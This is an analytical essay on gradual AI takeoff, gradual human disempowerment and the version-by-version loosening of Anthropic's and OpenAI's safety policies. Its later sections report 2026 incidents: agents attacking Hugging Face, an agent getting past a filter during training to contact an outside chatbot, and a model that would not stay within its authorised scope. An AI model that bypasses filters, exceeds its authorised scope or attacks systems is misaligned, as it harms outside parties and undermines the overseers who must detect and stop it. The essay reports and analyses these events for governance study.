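The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast by ordinary standards, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems would transform the world before the most powerful ones existed, which would give researchers some time to try out safety methods and governments some time to respond. But Christiano warned that this might all happen within a few years, and that people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

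OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applies similar reasoning to iterative deployment, the company's policy of releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from each. OpenAI follows this policy because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong and it is hard to plan for a technology nobody has used. It argues that a gradual transition gives people time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulations. A gradual transition also lets people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". Unlike the other reasons, this one means that people will form some of their preferences during the transition, and the transition may partly shape those preferences.

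OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, according to its *How we think about safety and alignment*. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI connects the earlier view with its decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses. Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, objected that the new account subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such a rule would miss harm that emerges only over many releases, even if it might catch harm that a single release can cause.

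*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest case for a slow takeoff that its authors could make, which they found stronger than they had expected. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* agrees that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well, but argues that it is not safer in every way. For example, several very capable AIs might exist at once, and the safe ones would then have to compete with others built with fewer precautions.

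According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky thinks AI progress may look gradual only in hindsight, to someone who knows which measure to plot. He has said that he mainly expects the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, people are unlikely to notice the earlier stages as they happen and will get little use out of them.

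### How quickly people get used to AI

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes how each advance quickly stops seeming remarkable. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects.

Altman considers this mostly good news. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects people to find new things to do and "new things to want". He imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago deciding that many modern jobs are fake, just games for people with plenty of food. Altman hopes that the jobs of the distant future will look equally fake to us but feel important to the people who do them.

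The farmer directly compares the two ends of a long chain of changes, and Altman sides with the people at the end. This seems reasonable, since few office workers would want to go back to subsistence farming, and the farmer might have thought better of office jobs after a winter with enough to eat. But as people get used to each advance, their baseline also shifts, which makes it harder to see how far things have moved.

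In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thinks that even now people mostly ignore AI rather than being used to it. They are busy, so they adopt a few easy uses, take these for granted and don't notice how much more the systems could do. If so, the lack of protest is weak evidence that people accept what is happening.

### Why institutions have needed people

In 2019, Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning causes harm by making people better at getting what they can measure. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this kind of worry into a general argument that doesn't require any AI to rebel or even to want power.

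Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states so often give people what they want. They think this is partly because people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because the systems have never been able to run without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because she earns a wage too. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour.

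Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both. If it replaces most workers, they will lose their bargaining power and much of their spending power.

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas have needed human followers to survive. A harmful ideology can spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but if it ruins its followers, it eventually runs short of them. AI systems that write, recommend and read content could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality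 after a few lines of prompting.

States have needed people to pay taxes, fight, police the streets and apply the law. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use discretion in hard cases. Rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources, need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make governments everywhere less dependent on their citizens and less accountable to them, while also doing the work of soldiers and clerks.

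Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but lose influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states that govern them. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, and humanity could even die out.

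### From one insurer to a dependent state

An invented example shows how such a chain could start with one company. Two insurers employ people to handle claims, and each earns 10 units of profit. If one switches to AI, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both switch, competition lowers their prices and each earns 7. An insurer earns more by switching whatever its rival does, so one switches and then the other does. Customers gain, but both insurers end up with less profit than they started with, even though neither changed its mind about anything and each accepted the only step it had to decide on.

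The remaining staff may not see a problem at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while machines take over the early tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. Meanwhile, students stop training to handle claims because they expect the jobs to disappear. After ten years, an insurer that wanted to return to human staff would struggle to find any.

As other industries do the same, the government collects less tax from wages. It taxes the growing profits instead and uses some of the money to pay every household an income. The figures below are invented. They assume that wages are taxed at 30 per cent, profits are taxed at 20 per cent, and ordinary households own no shares.

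| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 280 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 56 |
| State payments to households | 0 | 30 |
| Household income after tax | 42 | 44 |
| Money left for the state | 26 | 32 |

Households have slightly more to spend, the state has more money for schools and roads, and the economy has tripled. But if half the workers went on strike for a year, the state would now lose 3 of its 62 units of revenue in wage tax alone, compared with 9 of 26 before AI. Companies now provide nine-tenths of the revenue, so when they threaten to move abroad, the government has good reason to give them what they want. It also starts using their systems to assess taxes and decide who receives payments.

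Each domain can speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even attempts to help can backfire, a problem Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden". In the example, the state replaced the households' lost wages, which made them depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Similarly, a government that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they read.

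### Noticing, judging and reversing

A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to correct mistakes, but they can use these chances only if they notice the change, judge it by a standard that has not shifted with it, and can still reverse it. Different conditions fail in different parts of the scenario.

| Change | Condition likely to fail first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers replace their staff | Reversing | A company that goes back alone loses money |
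| The state comes to rely on AI profits | Noticing | Household incomes are rising |
| Laws become too complex to read without AI | Noticing | Few people can tell what a new law does |
| AI companions replace many friends and partners | Judging | People come to want what the companions offer |
| AI replaces soldiers and police | Reversing | Protesters have no one to win over |

Only the companion example clearly involves a change of values. The insurers are responding to competition, and each would be glad if both could go back. People who live under an automated police force may hate it as much as they would have at the start, but they can no longer do anything about it. So a study that found people's values unchanged would not prove that they were still in control.

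The companions also create a problem for how Kulveit and colleagues define alignment. They call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies people's preferences, but they acknowledge that culture shapes those preferences. Suppose AI companions lead people to expect endless patience from a friend and to find other humans tiresome. A culture full of such companions might then satisfy people better than the old one, and so count as more aligned. Kulveit and colleagues reply that we can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. That is true, but such studies need a definition of welfare, and the people who write it may by then have grown up with the companions.

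The conditions also affect how much safety the extra stages add. Suppose people have an even chance of correcting course at each of five stages. The chance that they miss all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so five stages are far safer than one. But suppose each missed stage halves their chance at the next, because they have lost some influence or got used to the change. The chance that they miss all five is then about 30 per cent, and adding more stages would never bring it below about 29 per cent. Most of the benefit of a gradual takeoff would then come from the first few stages, when there is the least to object to. If the chance of correcting course keeps shrinking, the outcome amounts to lock-in, even though nobody planned it.

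Kulveit and colleagues suggest keeping records that would help with the first two conditions. Governments could track the share of output produced by AI, separately from labour and capital. Researchers could estimate how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular writing and music people still create, and how complex new laws are. People in 2046 could then compare their figures with those from 2026 instead of relying on memory.

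The third condition is harder to secure. Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on what AI may own or decide, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important work. They expect these measures to be mainly stopgaps. In their view, the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that refuse the limits may become the richest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also says that much of the necessary work lies outside the AI systems themselves, in managing how society adopts them and making sure people can meet their needs.

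### Gains at each step and the worst case

*Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (Ngo, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a more general explanation of how people can lose their independence through sensible steps. Ngo defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. Economists tend to consider what a choice adds at the margin, but Ngo thinks political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. A tyrant who executes only a few people can still control a whole society, because his subjects denounce one another to prove their loyalty.

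The two ways of thinking lead to opposite conclusions about the household figures above. At the margin, households gain because their income rises from 42 to 44, but in the worst case the government stops the payments and they are left with 14.

Ngo's example is the movement of American manufacturing abroad. This made economic sense, but Ngo says it has left most US military supply chains dependent on production in China. Ngo accepts that two countries that depend on each other may be less likely to go to war, but thinks the United States has become the more dependent of the two. One reader replied that a country can pay to keep the factories it needs, and that this costs less than restricting trade. Governments could similarly pay people to stay able to run a power grid or a court without AI. But those skills would look useless in every ordinary year, so governments would be tempted to cut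 the funding in each budget.

Ngo recommends defending Schelling fences such as strong property rights, and is wary of an annual tax on land value, partly because it would weaken the idea that people own what they have already bought. A supporter of the tax replied that the government could share the revenue equally, so that anyone could afford an average plot. This is a fair point, but landowners would then depend on the government to keep making the payments, as the households do in the AI example.

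Several readers pointed out that economists already study threats, commitments and trust, so Ngo may be criticizing an old-fashioned kind of economics. Ngo also concedes that forecasters who think in economic terms predicted the spread of AI and the huge investment in it. Ngo's discussion of AGI mostly lists ideas that seem too economic, such as paying AIs to cooperate with people, without explaining what is wrong with them. The post therefore gives a useful test for each step, but little evidence about how AI will affect anyone's autonomy.

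### Replies to the disempowerment argument

If developers can build AI that reliably serves its user, people might not lose touch with what is happening. Each citizen could have an AI delegate that explained new laws, warned her when she was losing influence and negotiated for her. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such delegates, but they deny that aligning individual AIs is enough. An insurer's AI may do exactly what the insurer wants, which is to replace its staff before its rival does. Delegates could solve that problem only by reaching agreements that bound everyone, and somebody would have to enforce them. Delegates would be most useful for helping people notice changes, and they might also help people judge those changes by reminding them what they used to want.

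Another reply is that people will keep power as owners and voters. In the household example, profits after tax are 224 units. If ordinary households owned half of the companies, they would receive 112 units. Their wages would bring this to 126, even if the state paid them nothing. Broad ownership would therefore remove most of the worst case, as long as the law still protected that ownership. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from Millidge that owning capital may not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But losing power to entrepreneurs is much less severe than being unable to afford food, so this history supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

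Voters might also use their power while they have it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with another source of income doesn't have to stop answering to its citizens. However, Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army, courts and offices, and AI might remove that need too. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who write about the far future make too little use of economics, political science and law, and that these disciplines make bad futures look less likely. But it also says that liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps radically, to make room for AIs as a new kind of participant.

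The gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of them, points out. If AI progress stalled while people still did a third of all work, workers could cause serious trouble by striking, and the state would still need their taxes.

Finally, people may come to approve of the new arrangements, and they may be right to. Suppose a claims handler loses her job, lives on state payments and finds that she prefers gardening. Her starting values would have rejected this life, but she may have learned something about what suits her. Her approval is weaker evidence that losing power is acceptable. She has experienced both gardening and handling claims, but unless the government has tried to stop the payments, she hasn't yet needed the influence she lost.

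### Delegation and reversal so far

AI companies intend to delegate a great deal to AI. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* states that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its researchers. Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day and for increasingly important tasks. The first statement is a forecast, and the second doesn't show how much decision-making people have handed over, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe still decides what to cook.

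OpenAI has also reversed a step, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes. The company gave limited internal access to a model trained to work on one task for a long time, then paused access when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and gave users more control. OpenAI regards this as support for iterative deployment, and it is for faults like these, because the staff noticed the unwanted actions, still considered them unwanted, and could switch the model off.

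All three conditions are easier to meet inside one company with a new model that few people depend on. An economy that had run on such models for ten years could not pause them as easily. People may also be watching for the wrong kind of event. After the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the analyst Brian Jackson told Fortune (2026) that part of the singularity would be an AI "escaping the sandbox", the closed environment where developers test it. The insurers' systems keep doing the work people gave them without ever escaping.

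OpenAI's proposals suggest that it doesn't expect visible stages to be enough. The company favours releasing AI in small steps, but a text reproduced in *OpenAI industrial policy for the intelligence age* says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI accepts that the basic social and economic contract may have to change. It also wants an organisation through which the world could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. This would help with the insurers' problem on a larger scale, since a company could stop without losing its place to a rival. But countries would have to create the organisation while they could still bear the consequences of using it.

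## AI safety rules revised version by version

The case for releasing AI in small steps resembles an older case for governing in small steps. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't settle their values first, list every possible policy and then work out which one serves those values best, because they know too little and disagree about the values. But they can compare the present policy with a few slightly different ones, pick one, and adjust it once they see the results. People with different aims can often agree on a small change. Lindblom's example was an extension of old-age insurance, which liberals wanted in order to strengthen welfare programmes and conservatives wanted in order to reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

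The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) for what he called piecemeal social engineering. A reformer who changes one institution at a time can compare the results with what he expected and undo a mistake without much harm. Rebuilding a whole society changes so many things at once that the reformer can't tell which change caused which result.

Lindblom admitted that muddling through can miss excellent policies simply because no series of small steps from past policies leads towards them. It can also lead to terrible policies. Officials usually compare each revision with the previous version, so a rule can change a lot without anyone comparing the latest version with the first.

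### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the best-documented example in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers expected no damage to the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They investigated, concluded that a ring would still seal with much deeper erosion, and judged the risk acceptable. On later flights they found more erosion, and then that gas had got past a main ring. In 1985 they found that a main ring had burned through and the backup behind it was damaged. Each time, the engineers found an explanation and a reason to think the remaining safety margin was enough.

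In January 1986, the forecast for the morning of the space shuttle Challenger's launch was very cold. Engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

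Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat as normal something they would once have taken as a warning. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Nothing suggests that they had come to care less about astronauts' lives, but their beliefs about how much damage was safe had changed. Popper's check failed too, because the engineers kept revising their expectations to fit the previous flights. In an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to the claim that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a safety factor of three, since the rings weren't supposed to erode at all.

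Vaughan chose to study a disaster, so her book can't show how often accepting unexpected findings leads to one. Engineers accept many such findings that turn out to be harmless, and NASA would rarely have flown if it had stopped for every one.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has revised its main safety policy eight times and published every version. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stricter the safeguards it needed. Anthropic committed to pause if the abilities got ahead of the safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

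The first version also specified how Anthropic would know when to pause. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts better methods. The tests would give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that level.

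Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental". The table lists Anthropic's position on pausing in each version and the main reason it gave for the changes.

| Version | Pausing without adequate safeguards | Main reason given for the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | (First version) |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Don't train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Fixed tests and methods had gone out of date |
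| 2.1, March 2025 | Same as 2.0 | Dangerous abilities don't arrive grouped in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same as 2.0 | The likely threats didn't call for protection against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if its close competitors all have strong safeguards and it doesn't yet match them | If one company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
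| 3.1, April 2026 | Same as 3.0, but states that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | No change listed | None given for new powers over outside review |
| 3.3, May 2026 | No change listed | A threshold for new biological and chemical weapons didn't match the threat well |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No change listed | The threshold for automated AI research had proved hard to define |

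### Small steps and then a break

The commitment not to go ahead without safeguards appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and in the versions of March 2025 and May 2025, but Anthropic changed the rules for deciding when the commitment applied. In version 2.0, it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the dangerous level. It also raised the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer.

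On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the first version. One round of tests was three days late, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic relaxed both requirements in the next version. This resembles the O-ring case on a small scale, though the reasons were plausible and Anthropic published its lapses. The three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and nobody could measure a sixfold buffer with confidence. The timing of version 2.2 is harder to excuse, because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

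Other early changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.0 brought in internal critics and outside experts and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.1 added a threshold for AI that could help states build weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic's policy on competitors changed in two steps. In 2023, the company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0 also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), then made competitors central to the policy. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all its close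 competitors are being careful. This promise doesn't cover a close race in which some competitors are careless.

Most of the change in the pause commitment therefore came in one large step. Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and explained it in public, and newspapers reported it as a retreat. For example, *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in *The Indian Express*, described a "dramatic shift". People could see that something had changed without consulting the 2023 text, so this wasn't the kind of slide Vaughan describes.

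However, the rewrite may have made later weakening harder to notice. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports a fear among observers that risk could now rise gradually, with no single point that triggers an alarm. The threshold for automated AI research is an example. In version 3.0, a model would cross it by being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic reworded this threshold in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI's help, and AI restores the usual pace. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, but this doesn't cross the threshold in version 3.4 because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing AI improvement,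 and a steady pace may stay steady.

Four months later, Anthropic decided it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the announcement through three versions of the company's stock market prospectus.

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past.
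- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

In 2023, Anthropic guessed that a model able to give a massive boost to AI research would need ASL-4 safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to pause until they were in place. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold leads to plans for security research, detailed records of AI development, and outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

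### Whether Anthropic's values changed

Anthropic attributed version 3.0 mostly to changes in its beliefs and circumstances. Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. American politics had also moved towards competitiveness and growth, and some safeguards needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve.

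Under the head teacher's test, the question is whether the Anthropic of 2023, given these facts, would have accepted version 3.0. The first version contains evidence on both sides. In it, Anthropic already anticipated reckless competitors, and in a footnote it rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. By 2026, Anthropic was arguing that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. This looks like a change of principle, from answering for its own conduct to judging the overall result. But the footnote's stated purpose was to avoid a "race to the bottom". If Anthropic later concluded that restraint by one company wouldn't prevent such a race, the same purpose could support a different rule.

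Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It changed the rule because of a forecast. A company with foresight might do that, but so might one that had begun to find the rule inconvenient.

Some of the people had changed too. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another, though he credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. Both could be right, since people can rely on a promise that was unwise to make.

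### OpenAI's parallel changes

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has moved in a similar direction. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower on a four-level scale. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the scale with two thresholds, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

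Each company's exception depends on what the others do, so when one company relaxes its rules, the next has a reason to do the same, much as one insurer's switch to AI gave its rival a reason to follow. This dependence could also make the rules stricter. If Anthropic's close competitors all adopted strong safeguards, version 3.0 would require Anthropic to match them.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026, which is evidence against a one-way slide. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, another agent got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot during training. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, announced a much wider pause covering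 its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the events of the previous few months had convinced him AI companies must slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues,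 and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, though he recommends that the law require 60 to 90. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too little and assumes, optimistically, that Claude would take six more generations to go from the start of self-improvement to a dangerous level of ability. Six waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, or about 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each.

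These pauses show that, at least for a few weeks, people in both companies met the three conditions for correcting course: they could still notice a problem, call it one and stop work. But the pauses don't restore Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Whether it stops therefore depends on what its leaders believe at the time, so if those beliefs drift, its decisions about pausing will too.

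A long pause has also become more expensive. The first version committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford one, but the governance commitments in version 3.0 omit this promise. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026. It owes this money even if the business does badly. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a year without a new model could hurt it badly.

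### Comparing with the original text

The easiest remedy is to compare each new version of the rules with the first. Anthropic keeps every version online, but its own comparisons mostly cover one revision at a time. Its marked-up copies show changes from the previous version, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the last such report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, instead compares the rewritten policy with the original commitment to pause.

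Anthropic does better with its safety goals, because its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves former goals in their original wording. In February 2026, for example, the company set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It declared the goal met in October, and readers can check the result against the February wording to see whether the goal had become easier in the meantime.

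Comparing each version with the 2023 text can't stop a change, as version 3.0 showed, but it makes a change harder to overlook. It can also make a correction look like a retreat. When Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, it gave up a number it had no reliable way to measure. A critic who counted every departure from the 2023 text as a loss would have wanted Anthropic to keep pretending it could measure the buffer.

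### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. The US Congress attached one to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. When the deadline came, Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. The government used one of those two to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it, and let the power itself lapse in 2020. The clause forced Congress to vote, but by the first vote the new powers had become normal, and Congress kept most of them.

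Anthropic could apply the same idea to its exceptions. The rule that lets it go ahead when careless competitors are close could expire after two years, restoring the original commitment to pause unless the board voted otherwise. If that commitment was a mistake, though, it would return by default, perhaps while the board was occupied with other matters. A sunset clause can also remove a good safeguard, so much depends on which rule expires and what replaces it.

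### Outside audit

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its research more closely than before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026 and accepts no payment for such work. METR also reviewed a private copy of the August risk report. The public version put the acceleration in AI progress at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, as Zinner reports, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The public statement was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had already warned that this might be imminent, so the audit may not have caused the announcement.

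METR couldn't publish everything it knew, because Anthropic had redacted parts of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

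The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) proposes making such audits compulsory, modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires American companies to assess their financial controls and many of them to have an independent auditor verify the assessment. But auditors normally check a company against its current rules. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy covers only whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, so Anthropic could pass every year while the policy moved further from its first version. Having the auditor also report the total change since that version would solve this problem. If a rule is mistaken, auditing makes things worse because it puts pressure on the company to obey the rule. An auditor in 2024 would have faulted Anthropic for testing three days late, and the company might have responded by running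 faster, poorer tests.

### Fixed red lines

Anthropic's original commitment was itself a red line, and it worked while it was practical to keep. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which were in place when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It then rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the original commitment would have been much harder to keep.

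A rule is easier to keep when people can tell whether it has been broken without measuring an AI's abilities. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. On the day version 3.0 took effect, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its usage rules, and both sides knew what that would involve. By contrast, even METR and Anthropic weren't sure whether the company was past the threshold for automated research in July.

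It also helps if someone outside the company enforces the rules. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei now wants a law that would let the authorities block the training or release of a model that falls short of the safety standards for its abilities. Neither Anthropic nor its American rivals could then exempt themselves when competition made the rule a disadvantage, which would remove much of the reason for the exceptions.

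But a legislature that sets a threshold in the wrong place may take years to move it. In 2023, Anthropic planned to require ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could complete half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own. A year later, it decided that this ability didn't call for such strict safeguards. If Congress had made the 2023 threshold law, developers might have had to hold back models no more dangerous than those already in use. A rule that grounded the shuttle after any O-ring damage might have seemed just as excessive in 1981, though it might have prevented the loss of Challenger in 1986.
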